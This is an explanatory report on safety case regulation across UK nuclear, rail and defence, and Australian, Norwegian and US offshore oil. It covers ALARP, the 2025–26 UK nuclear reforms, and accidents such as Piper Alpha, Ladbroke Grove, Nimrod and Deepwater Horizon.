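# Safety case regimes in nuclear power, rail, defence and offshore oil outside the UK

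## What is a safety case, and how does the UK nuclear regulator judge one?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, together with the evidence behind that argument. The organisation that runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or another independent reviewer examines it. British regulators call the organisation running the system the duty holder, because it creates the risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. On a nuclear site, the duty holder is the company with the site licence, and it cannot pass that responsibility to the reactor's designer or a contractor. Definitions differ slightly between industries. In Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence ties the argument to a given application and operating environment, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear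 sites in Great Britain, expects a justification at each stage of an installation's life.

Safety cases belong to goal-based regulation, in which the rules set the safety outcome and leave the means to the duty holder. Prescriptive rules instead specify the equipment, design or procedure. British nuclear law uses both. An employer must reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a goal. It must also keep each worker's radiation dose under 20 millisieverts a year, a fixed limit that ONR counts as prescriptive. An inspector can check a fixed rule quickly, but whoever writes the rule must already know the right answer. Goals suit plants that differ from one another, and the duty holder uses the safety case to explain how it has chosen to meet them.

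Safety cases developed in nuclear licensing, which is still governed by the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on this North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case. He also recommended moving oversight from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety. Regulations of 1992 then barred operators from running an installation without HSE's acceptance, which is a regulator's formal decision that the case is adequate. Britain's railways followed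 in 1994, the armed forces adopted safety cases for ships, aircraft and weapons, and Australia built an offshore regime modelled on Britain's.

### From the licence to the last demolition

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a licence from ONR, which attaches conditions to it. Three of these conditions create the safety case regime. Licence Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing its safety cases. Condition 23(1) requires it to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which the operation must stay. Condition 15 requires it to review and reassess its cases periodically. ONR reminds its inspectors that most licence conditions set goals in this way and leave the detail to the licensee. The licensee's duties therefore depend largely on the meaning of "adequate", which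 ONR judges against the general law, above all the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

A plant needs several safety cases over its life. ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, sets out the usual sequence. The early design case is mostly a statement of intent that covers the main hazards, the design philosophy, and the reasons for confidence that the plant could be built and run safely. Before construction, the licensee has to justify the detailed design, since a poor layout is hard to correct once the concrete has set. Before operation, it has to show that the plant as built meets the criteria and confirm the operating limits. The operating case then changes with every significant modification, equipment failure or inspection finding. After shutdown, the licensee needs further cases for removing the fuel, dismantling the plant and clearing the site. ONR can set hold points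 between stages, which the licensee may not pass until ONR has enough confidence in the next step.

Condition 15 sets no interval for the periodic review, but ONR expects one at least every ten years unless the licensee has a robust reason for waiting longer. The reviewers compare the plant with current standards, including those introduced since it opened, and look at ageing, staffing and operating experience as well as the engineering. They also look at least ten years ahead. If the licensee cannot make an adequate case for that whole period, it needs an adequate case for the present and a plan for reaching a safe shutdown date.

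At every stage, ONR wants to be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is what the duty holder asserts, for instance that the fuel will stay intact as a barrier against radioactive release in normal running and in foreseeable faults. The argument explains why the claim follows from what the duty holder knows. The evidence might include engineering calculations, checks on the computer codes behind them, test results and operating records. ONR prescribes no notation or document structure, but it does list symptoms of a bad case, including poorly supported claims that an operator will act in time and a justification of the residual risk "bolted on" after the design decisions. The case must also produce usable outputs, such as operating rules, maintenance schedules and training requirements, so that operators can apply its conclusions.

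### The inspector's yardstick

Inspectors judge a case using the Safety Assessment Principles, a set of expectations that ONR last issued in 2014 and redrafted in 2026. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), uses "must" in eight fundamental principles because they closely follow legal and international obligations, and "should" in nearly all the rest. The principles are guidance for inspectors, who choose the ones relevant to the plant and examine samples of the case, going deeper where the hazard is greater or the technology newer. A duty holder may argue for another route if it can satisfy the inspector that the outcome is as safe.

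In the Principles, ONR also sets two numerical levels for each kind of risk. It regards a risk above the upper level, called the basic safety level, as unacceptable. Inspectors stop seeking improvements if a credible estimate puts the risk below the lower level, which the 2026 draft renames the regulatory focus level.

| Accident risk, per year | Unacceptable above | No further regulatory effort below |
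|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at one facility giving someone off the site 100 to 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accidents at one facility giving someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents killing 100 people or more, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

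These figures have no legal force, and the duty holder's legal obligation is the same above, between and below the two levels. ONR uses them to decide where to focus its attention. An old plant above the upper level may keep running if the licensee can demonstrate that no further measure is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk soon. Otherwise ONR considers closing the plant or restricting its work.

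That obligation is ALARP. The duty holder must bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the sacrifice needed for further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety they bring. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The judge described weighing the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. A duty holder may therefore have to adopt a measure even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit, and must prove gross disproportion to avoid doing so.

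ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide from October 2025, asks what more the duty holder could do and why it should not do it. For familiar hazards, the answer usually lies in relevant good practice, meaning the controls that have reduced similar risks far enough elsewhere, so in practice nobody weighs every detail. Good practice need not be best practice, and the duty holder may propose an alternative that works equally well. ONR does not consider whether the company can afford a measure. It accepts cost-benefit analysis as part of the argument but not as all of it, and a licensee cannot use such analysis to reject good practice without offering an equivalent.

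### A worked example

Take an invented plant with one fault that matters. The fault occurs once in 100 years, the protection system fails once in every 100 demands, and when both happen an exposed worker dies one time in ten. The worker's yearly risk of death is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

That is ten times better than the unacceptable level and ten times worse than the level at which inspectors stop seeking further improvements. The licensee is in the middle band, so it has to argue that it has done all that is reasonably practicable.

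Suppose that an engineer proposes a second, independent barrier which would cut the risk tenfold, to 1 in 1,000,000. Fifty workers face this risk and the plant has 30 years to run. The barrier would avert

(0.00001 − 0.000001) × 50 × 30 = 0.0135 deaths.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives the official estimate of the cost to society of one fatal injury as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Three quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for such things as lost output. The barrier's benefit is then 0.0135 × £2,264,000, or about £30,600.

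If the licensee only had to break even, it could refuse to spend more than the benefit is worth. The gross disproportion test raises that limit, but no court has fixed by how much. HSE reports a rule of thumb from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, under which a licensee should accept costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. With a factor of three, the licensee should install the barrier if it costs less than about £91,700. It would have no argument for refusing at £60,000 but a respectable one at £500,000, unless the barrier is already good practice at similar plants.

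The threshold depends on the assumptions behind it. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent a year, which lowers the threshold to roughly £73,000. The reliability of the protection system is a larger uncertainty. If the system fails once in 30 demands instead of once in 100, the benefit more than triples and the threshold rises to about £306,000. Such failure rates are often hard to establish, and a licensee who dislikes a proposal has an incentive to choose the lower one. HSE therefore recommends varying the assumptions to check whether the conclusion still holds. The sums are also small by the standards of nuclear engineering, so a regulator who relied on this calculation alone would rarely get a second barrier. This is one good reason to start from established practice.

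### The reset of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a review of this system, led by the economist John Fingleton. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) complained that regulation had become "increasingly complex and bureaucratic", with long delays for often marginal benefit. In the final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) argued that safety cases should be documents for running the plant, but that licensees had come to write them for the regulator's approval. He wanted them to be shorter, and wanted the people closest to the hazard to remove redundant checks. In the defence programme he found several layers of reviewers examining the same technical detail.

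Fingleton also argued more broadly that ALARP had become a ratchet. He said duty holders treated guidance as mandatory because complying took less effort than arguing, and each new plant's features then became the good practice expected of the next. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money had been spent. Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters to the design, whose benefit Fingleton estimated at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

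These stories are persuasive only up to a point, because the Taskforce chose them and did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. In the passage on safety cases, Fingleton gives no figures for their length or for the amount of duplicated work. In one of his own examples, though, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months under the existing rules by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. Some of the trouble therefore comes from licensees who do not use the freedom they have, as Fingleton himself says.

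The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. In their March response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers called safety cases "excessively detailed" and promised concise ones that duty holders own and understand, in place of documents that consultancies write to tick a regulator's boxes. By June, ONR had replaced two older guides on safety cases with a single one, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. The licensee's duties under Conditions 14, 15 and 23 did not change. The complaint about paperwork is not new. The new guide's appendix reproduces a list of similar faults from the Nimrod review, the 2009 inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft.

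The redrafted Principles followed on 27 July. ONR (2026) describes them as much shorter and clearer that a safety case is mainly for the operator's own managers and staff. The "numerical targets" are now called "risk indicators", and the "basic safety objectives" are called "regulatory focus levels", so that nobody mistakes the latter for objectives. The accident figures in the table above did not change, but several dose figures rose. For example, the level below which inspectors do not intervene rose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for a member of the public near a normally operating site.

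The draft also covers safety cases that a licensee writes using artificial intelligence (AI), which it does not ban. The owner of the case should apply enough oversight to be sure that the generated material suits its purpose, and should tell the reader where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. The June guide is a little stricter, since under it licensees should be open about where and how they have used AI at all, whether to draft text, assemble arguments or carry out safety analysis. Under both documents, responsibility stays with the duty holder. ONR used AI, under human oversight, to help draft the new Principles.

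Defenders of the old dose figures, who fear weaker protection, say that these only told inspectors when to stop pressing and never bound anyone, as Fingleton reports. Fingleton answers that licensees and regulators alike treated them as targets. If he is right, the new name deals with the misunderstanding, but raising the numbers is a separate decision that needs its own defence. The old figure of 0.02 millisieverts a year comes from dividing the yearly risk of death that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, one in a million, by the 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert assumed in the standard radiation model. On the same model, the new figure of 0.1 millisieverts means a risk of five in a million. The government has said that it will not revise the model, and ONR still bases its framework on the one-in-a-million boundary. ONR defends the new figure by citing likely doses around sites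 and how accurately they can be measured. The new figure does allow a higher risk, but the increase is small given that the average person in Britain receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The legal limit for the public stays at 1 millisievert a year.

The law of gross disproportion may matter more. Fingleton thinks the case law is inconsistent, and cites a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Fingleton proposed a plain test of proportionality instead. In the example above, dropping the factor of three would cut what the licensee must be ready to spend from £91,700 to £30,600. Ministers have been more cautious. They undertook to define gross disproportion in legislation while maintaining the present level of protection. The definition could maintain or weaken that protection, depending on the factor it implies.

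The government's plans for ONR also raise a worry about its independence. In its 2025 guide, ONR told inspectors that it had no lawful authority to weigh matters such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". The government intends to change that and give ONR a statutory objective of furthering growth, climate and national security goals. After Piper Alpha, Britain removed offshore safety from the Department of Energy, partly because one body should not both promote and police an industry. The new objective would move ONR some way towards that arrangement without recreating it, so critics have reason to watch how inspectors use it.

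As of 5 December 2026, the final Principles do not appear to have been published, so the 2014 edition remains in force and the new dose figures are still proposals. ONR (2025) first planned to publish the final version in summer 2026, but by July ONR had moved the date to December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR also planned to revise the risk framework after receiving the findings of a government panel on tolerable risk. Those findings were due in June but had not reached ONR by late July.

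## What happened when rail, defence and Australia's offshore industry adopted safety cases?

A nuclear licensee writes its own safety case, and a government regulator judges it. Rail, defence and Australia's offshore industry adopted the safety case but divided the work differently, and each had a serious accident that exposed a weakness. On Britain's railways, the company that owned the track judged the safety cases of the operators that paid to use it. In defence, manufacturers write much of the safety case for the ministry that buys their equipment. In Australia, a government regulator judged offshore safety cases, but other authorities were at first responsible for the integrity of oil wells.

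### Rail

Britain began to break up its nationalised railway in 1994. A new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, and separate train operators paid to use them. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* created a chain of approval for this new structure. Railtrack, as the "infrastructure controller", needed HSE to accept its safety case. Each train operator needed Railtrack to accept its own safety case at least 28 days before it ran a train, and could appeal to the Secretary of State if Railtrack refused. The operator had to revise the case whenever appropriate, seek fresh acceptance for any material change, and review the whole document at least every three years.

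HSE and Railtrack applied different tests when accepting safety cases. HSE had to be satisfied with Railtrack's case for health and safety. Railtrack had only to be satisfied that an operator's arrangements, combined with everyone else's, would let Railtrack fulfil its own safety duties. HSE received a copy of each case Railtrack accepted but did not have to approve it. Railtrack also earned its income from the operators, which gave it a commercial reason not to obstruct them.

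On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service leaving Paddington passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. Thames Trains and Railtrack both held accepted safety cases. Drivers had passed the same signal, SN109, at red eight times in the previous six years. Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, led the public inquiry. He found that the signal was hard to read, that Railtrack had failed to act on the earlier incidents, and that Thames Trains' driver training had serious faults. The driver had qualified only two weeks before, and his training had not covered the signal's history.

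Ministers changed the rules before Cullen reported. His hearings on the crash ended on 28 September 2000, according to The National Archives' *Health and Safety Executive* catalogue, and his two reports came out in June and September 2001. On 2 October 2000, ministers made *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, which required every operator to get HSE's acceptance of its safety case. Railtrack still examined the operators' cases and had to commission an assessment from a competent body independent of Railtrack, but it could only recommend a decision, and HSE could decide without waiting for the recommendation. HSE could also order an operator to revise an accepted case if it explained why and allowed at least 28 days.

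In his second report, Cullen supported keeping safety cases, with HSE accepting them. He also recommended that Railtrack no longer be responsible for the industry's safety standards, which led to the creation of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Moving the acceptance of safety cases to HSE removed a conflict of interest but could not guarantee better scrutiny. In his first report, Cullen had criticised HSE's railway inspectors, who knew about the incidents at SN109 but trusted the companies too much and did not press them hard enough.

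Train operators' safety cases lasted only until 2006. Since then, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) have required anyone running trains on the main line to have a safety management system and a current safety certificate. Companies that manage the track need a similar authorisation. The certificate or authorisation shows that the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which took over rail safety from HSE in 2006, has accepted the holder's system. It lasts for up to five years, and the holder must apply for an amended one before making a substantial change to its operations.

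A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risks. RSSB's *Introduction to Safety Management System guidance* describes it as a framework for managing every risk of running a transport system, which no single document could be. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the 1994 and 2000 regulations defined a "safety case" only as a document containing a list of required particulars. An operator could satisfy that definition without setting out the claims, arguments and evidence that ONR looks for in a nuclear case.

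The government has to review ROGS at least every five years. In the 2021 review, the Department for Transport recommended keeping the regulations, according to *Second post implementation review of Railways and other guided transport systems* (2021), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises such reviews. There had been three reviews as of 2026, according to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*. ORR, which enforces the regulations, carries out the reviews for the department, so it also gathers the evidence on whether the regulations work.

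Railways still use the fuller kind of safety case for signalling and other technical systems. Suppliers of electronic signalling follow EN 50129, a European standard under which the case defines the system, describes how the supplier managed quality and safety, and presents the technical evidence that the equipment stays safe when parts of it fail. An independent assessor examines the case. Suppliers can write separate cases for a generic product, a type of application and a particular installation, so a railway that buys proven equipment can concentrate on whether local conditions match the supplier's assumptions. The case needs revising if those conditions change or the supplier modifies the equipment. Companies making significant changes to the railway itself must also use a common method of risk assessment, inherited from European law, in which an independent body checks their work.

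### Defence

The Ministry of Defence buys and operates its ships, aircraft and weapons, and is responsible for their safety. It passes part of the safety work to manufacturers through Defence Standard 00-56. The standard is not law and binds a contractor only when the ministry writes it into the contract, and the two sides can agree to drop or change requirements that do not fit the job. Contractors are still subject to general health and safety law.

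Under Issue 2 of the standard, from 1996, contractors had to carry out specified analyses, sort risks into fixed classes and assign prescribed levels of integrity to safety functions. In Issue 3, published in December 2004, the ministry set goals instead, and contractors could choose their own methods as long as they justified them in a safety case. The ministry's definition of a safety case included the usual structured argument and evidence, but added that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

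The current Issue 8 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) keeps that definition. The contractor must agree a plan with the ministry before starting any safety work. It keeps a log of hazards and tries to eliminate each one before relying on guards, procedures or protective clothing. It must gather several kinds of evidence so that one error does not undermine the whole argument. Its engineering work must also be able to find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. The contractor maintains the case throughout the contract and assesses how any change to the system affects safety. If the evidence is insufficient, it must explain why the system may still operate and how to limit the remaining risk.

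An "accountable person", rather than the contractor, accepts that risk, and only they can judge a risk to be tolerable and ALARP. In military aviation, people in designated posts, such as the aviation duty holder, make this judgement. For systems containing machine learning, the Ministry of Defence recognises that a contractor may be unable to trace a safety requirement through to the software meant to meet it. The contractor must then find another way to argue that the requirement has been met.

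Regulating by contract has its own difficulties. In Issue 8 the ministry changed "should" to "shall" throughout the requirements to avoid commercial ambiguity. It concedes that it cannot enforce a good safety culture through a contract, so it only encourages one. The ministry also may not own the safety case. If it wants to move support of the equipment to another company, the original contract must oblige the first contractor to hand the case over.

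The best-known failure of a defence safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government appointed to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched an air duct that was very hot, in a bay with no fire protection. The flaw had been in the design for decades, and the safety case was the best chance to find it.

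BAE Systems prepared that case for the ministry's Nimrod project team between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The assessors identified the risk of fire in the bay but wrongly rated it as improbable. In 2004, BAE presented its task as complete without making clear to the ministry that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the project team failed to check. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

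BAE had done most of this work before Issue 3 appeared, so the accident is poor evidence against goal-based standards in particular. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases more broadly for being too long, full of obscure language, and written by outside consultants with little help from the people who flew or maintained the aircraft. He compared the work on older aircraft to archaeology, because it meant digging up design documents to show that the original designers had met the standards of their day. Even someone who does this work diligently can miss a hazard such as a hot duct beside a fuel tank if they set out to confirm that the system is safe.

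He wanted short documents, written in-house and proportionate to the risk, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong. The ministry kept the name "safety case" but adopted many of his other proposals. In 2010, it set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the teams that buy and fly aircraft, and made named senior officers personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft they operate.

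Under Issue 8, the ministry appoints any independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to its safety information. Having the ministry make the appointment guards against an auditor who depends on the contractor for work, but it would not by itself have saved XV230, because QinetiQ was working for the ministry. Access helps only if the auditor reads the reports and compares them with the aircraft.

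### Australia's offshore industry

Australia's regime, modelled on Britain's, had its main test on 21 August 2009, when a well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea blew out beneath the drilling rig *West Atlas*. All 69 people on board escaped, but oil and gas leaked for more than ten weeks. A government commission of inquiry led by David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, traced the blowout to defective cement at the bottom of the well. The company, PTTEP Australasia, had not tested the cement properly or installed all the planned backup barriers.

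At the time, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority accepted safety cases for rigs and platforms, while the Northern Territory's resources department approved the plans for the well. Borthwick found the department's oversight badly inadequate. The rig's safety case could not make up for this, because well integrity was outside the safety authority's remit. Parliament extended that remit to wells in 2011 and to environmental management in 2012, when the authority became the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). Wells still have a management plan separate from the safety case, but NOPSEMA now assesses both.

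NOPSEMA now becomes involved at the design stage, one of the main changes in the 2024 safety regulations, which took effect on 12 June 2025. Anyone planning a new production or greenhouse gas storage facility must send NOPSEMA a design notification before construction starts, and early enough for its comments to influence the design. The notification must explain how the design reduces risk to ALARP, according to NOPSEMA's guide to the changes, *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*.

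NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) sets out the next steps. The facility first needs a registered operator, the company with day-to-day control, because nobody else may submit a safety case. The operator and NOPSEMA then agree the scope of validation, which determines what an independent expert will check. NOPSEMA will refuse a submission without this agreement, even if both sides think no validation is necessary. The operator must also provide documents showing that the workforce took an effective part in developing the case. Workers need to be able to form their own informed opinions about the dangers they face.

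NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new safety case, or to tell the operator that it needs longer and propose a timetable. It may ask for further information, but its policy is to do so no more than twice. It must accept the case if it is appropriate to the facility, has the required contents and, where applicable, includes adequate validation. If NOPSEMA plans to reject the case, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it, which restarts the 90 days. It must reject the new version if that still does not meet the criteria. NOPSEMA can also accept part of a case or attach conditions, but rarely does either.

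After acceptance, the operator may carry out only the activities described in the safety case, and only in the way it describes. Breaking this rule is an offence even if unintentional. The operator can use its own procedures for small changes. Converting a little-used storeroom into a gym would not usually need a revised safety case, but permanently disabling a subsea isolation valve would. NOPSEMA warns that a replacement part that looks identical may not be. In one accident, a crane's hoist motor was replaced with a similar-looking motor of the wrong size, which failed a week later. The 50-tonne load dropped about a metre, and a part that broke off killed a crew member.

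The rule on the valve also comes from the 2024 regulations. An operator must now list safety-critical controls in its safety case and submit a revision if it loses or removes one, with exceptions such as taking equipment out of service for testing. NOPSEMA says this clarifies what it already expected. The same regulations tightened the supervision of diving, gave health and safety representatives new training rights, and allowed them to request reviews of safety management documents.

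Other events that require a revision include outdated technical knowledge, a significant change to the safety management system, and a series of modifications that together raise the risk of a major accident. NOPSEMA can also request one, though the operator normally has 21 days to argue against it. NOPSEMA has 30 days to assess a revised case. The operator must also submit a revision every five years, and revisions made in the meantime do not restart the five-year period. It has to re-examine its assumptions in light of those five years and explain how it will keep its controls working as the facility ages. An Australian operator therefore has to investigate long service, which the Nimrod case had treated as a reason for confidence.

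NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance of a safety case if the operator ignores its safety duties, an inspector's notice or a requirement to revise the case, or if NOPSEMA has rejected a revised case. It must first give the operator at least 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. After withdrawal, the operator must make the facility safe and stop work until NOPSEMA accepts a new case. Because this sanction is so severe, NOPSEMA uses it only in extreme circumstances, when other enforcement has failed.

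## Why do Norway and the United States regulate offshore drilling without safety cases?

In Britain and Australia, nobody may run an offshore installation until a regulator has accepted its safety case. Norway and the United States have no such rule. Norway's regulator refuses to approve an operator's safety arrangements because it believes approval would shift responsibility from the company to the government. American regulators relied for decades on detailed technical rules. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, they also made operators run a safety management system, but did not adopt the safety cases that a presidential commission wanted.

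### Norway

In 1977 a well blew out on the Bravo platform in Norway's Ekofisk oil field. Three years later the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hotel for workers at the same field, capsized, and 123 of the 212 people on board died. Norway had used prescriptive rules until this run of accidents, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). The government then adopted internal control, under which each operator sets up its own system for managing risks and the regulator checks that it works. Lord Cullen used Norway's goal-setting rules as a model for Britain after Piper Alpha, as the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes, but Britain added the safety case.

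Norway calls its goal-based rules functional regulation. One such rule covers the system that releases gas from processing equipment in an emergency. The operator must design the system so that it "does not entail major harm to personnel and equipment". The rule gives no dimensions or distances. For those, a non-binding guideline refers to two standards: NORSOK S-001, from a Norwegian series, and ISO 13702, an international standard on controlling fires and explosions offshore. An operator that follows these standards complies automatically, but it may choose another design that meets the goal. Norwegian engineers therefore work with many detailed requirements, but most are in standards that industry and regulators can revise without changing the law. Norway also keeps some fixed rules, such as limits on shift length.

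The regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority. An operator needs its consent at set points in a project, including exploration drilling, putting a facility into service, making major modifications, running the facility beyond its design life and removing it. The application describes the operator's management system, the results of its risk analyses and its emergency planning. Havtil's *§ 25 Consent requirements for certain activities* allows it to require a new consent if the assumptions behind the existing one change significantly.

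Mobile rigs move between operators, so most also need an acknowledgement of compliance. This covers the rig's equipment, crew and management system, and it simplifies the consent process when an operator hires the rig. The scheme began as voluntary in August 2000 and later became compulsory. According to Havtil, 43 mobile units held an acknowledgement in October 2024.

Much of this paperwork would also appear in a safety case, but Havtil's consent expresses only confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the rules. It does not approve the facility, equipment or procedures. Havtil's *What is an acknowledgement of compliance* explains that companies are always responsible for their own operations, and that official approval would transfer some of this responsibility to the state.

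The distinction matters less in practice. In 2024 Havtil refused an acknowledgement to the *Shelf Drilling Barsk*, a rig due to start work for the oil company Equinor in May. The rig had to wait until October, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Authorities Clear Shelf Drilling's Jack-Up for Work with Equinor* (2024). A company refused an acknowledgement is no freer to drill than one whose safety case has been rejected. Norwegian operators must also do what they promised in their applications, just as British operators must follow their safety cases. A clearer difference is that a British operator keeps one accepted case up to date throughout an installation's life, while a Norwegian operator seeks consent for particular activities.

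Unions have a formal role in the system. Each application for consent includes a statement from the employees' elected representatives. Workers were used to clear requirements, so they were wary of functional rules at first and feared they could not judge the plans operators wrote for themselves. The regulator set up a safety forum where government, employers and unions discuss such concerns. Its specialists also meet operators' staff regularly at their onshore control rooms, and its officials told the National Academies that they preferred not to call this work "inspection".

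Some people criticise this closeness. An industry representative from another North Sea country with a similar regime reported political pressure for more distance between companies and regulators. A speaker from a coastal community thought operators had too much say over which risks to accept. The committee behind the 2018 report found no strong opposition, although it heard mostly from regulators, company representatives and union officials.

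### The American rules before Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it, as at Montara eight months earlier. The crew had run a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. The test showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread the result.

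The regulator at the time was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior. It relied mainly on prescriptive rules and checked whether companies complied. American offshore rules can be very specific. For example, they still require signs warning of hydrogen sulphide to be bright yellow with black lettering. But no rule required a regulator to review the results of the negative pressure test before the crew continued. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council thought such a requirement might have brought the leak to light.

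MMS often took years to write a rule, usually in response to past accidents, while companies moved into deeper water with new equipment. It was also short of inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico, where it most needed them, with about one for every 54 facilities, compared with one for every five in the Pacific. The same agency awarded drilling leases and collected the revenue from them, a conflict of interest that Britain had dealt with after Piper Alpha.

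President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the spill. In January 2011 it recommended a risk-based approach to each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". Operators would start with the riskiest areas, such as water deeper than 5,000 feet, complex geology and the Arctic. The Commission wanted this approach to supplement stricter prescriptive rules, at least as rigorous as those of other oil-producing countries.

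The Commission gave several reasons. Risks differed from one site to another, and the methods of both industry and government had fallen behind the technology. Contractors did much of the work critical to well safety, but MMS did not hold them accountable. In a North Sea safety case, the operator and the rig's owner must bring all the contractors into one plan. The Commission also distrusted the official injury figures, because the United States reported the highest rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest rate of injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

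In 2012 the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council suggested a hybrid system, in which operators would manage their own risks but need the regulator's explicit approval at critical points, such as after cementing a well or testing its barriers. This addresses the failure at Macondo more directly than a safety case does, because a regulator might accept an excellent safety case months before drilling and still not know when a well later fails a test.

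### What SEMS requires

The United States had already chosen another route when the Commission reported. Three months earlier, on 15 October 2010, the Department of the Interior had published its rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS). MMS had tried to introduce such a rule under several administrations, but the industry had resisted. The disaster overcame that resistance, and the government adopted the reform it was already preparing. In 2011 it made a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), responsible for offshore safety and left leasing to another agency.

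The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had recommended a set of practices, and SEMS made them compulsory. Each operator must analyse the hazards of its facilities and activities, write operating procedures, control changes, train its staff and investigate incidents. The rule lists these elements but sets no level of safety for the operator to reach.

At first, operators could audit themselves. BSEE found that many cared more about the documents than about using them, and had adopted standard programmes instead of designing their own. Its 2013 revision therefore required audits by accredited third parties. Workers also have stop-work authority to halt a job they consider dangerous.

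BSEE lacked the capacity to accredit auditors, so it left accreditation to the Center for Offshore Safety, a body within the American Petroleum Institute. When an audit finds deficiencies, the operator must send BSEE a plan for correcting them. The plan need not address their root causes, and BSEE has said it may need a new rule to require this, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The audits have also shown that some companies take SEMS much more seriously than others.

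Outside auditors may not have been the right remedy. According to the 2023 report, a committee that advised BSEE in 2012 on how to assess SEMS thought a truly independent team from inside the company might do better than a third party, and warned that audits alone would not improve safety. The National Academies also record that the Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, complained in 2016 that BSEE relied on third parties when it could have used its own power to inspect.

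Stop-work authority also does little for workers who expect to lose their jobs for using it. A few weeks before the blowout, researchers surveyed crews working for Transocean, the owner of the *Deepwater Horizon*. About 46 per cent of respondents thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). The Chemical Safety Board concluded that SEMS relied too heavily on stop-work authority and did not protect workers from retaliation.

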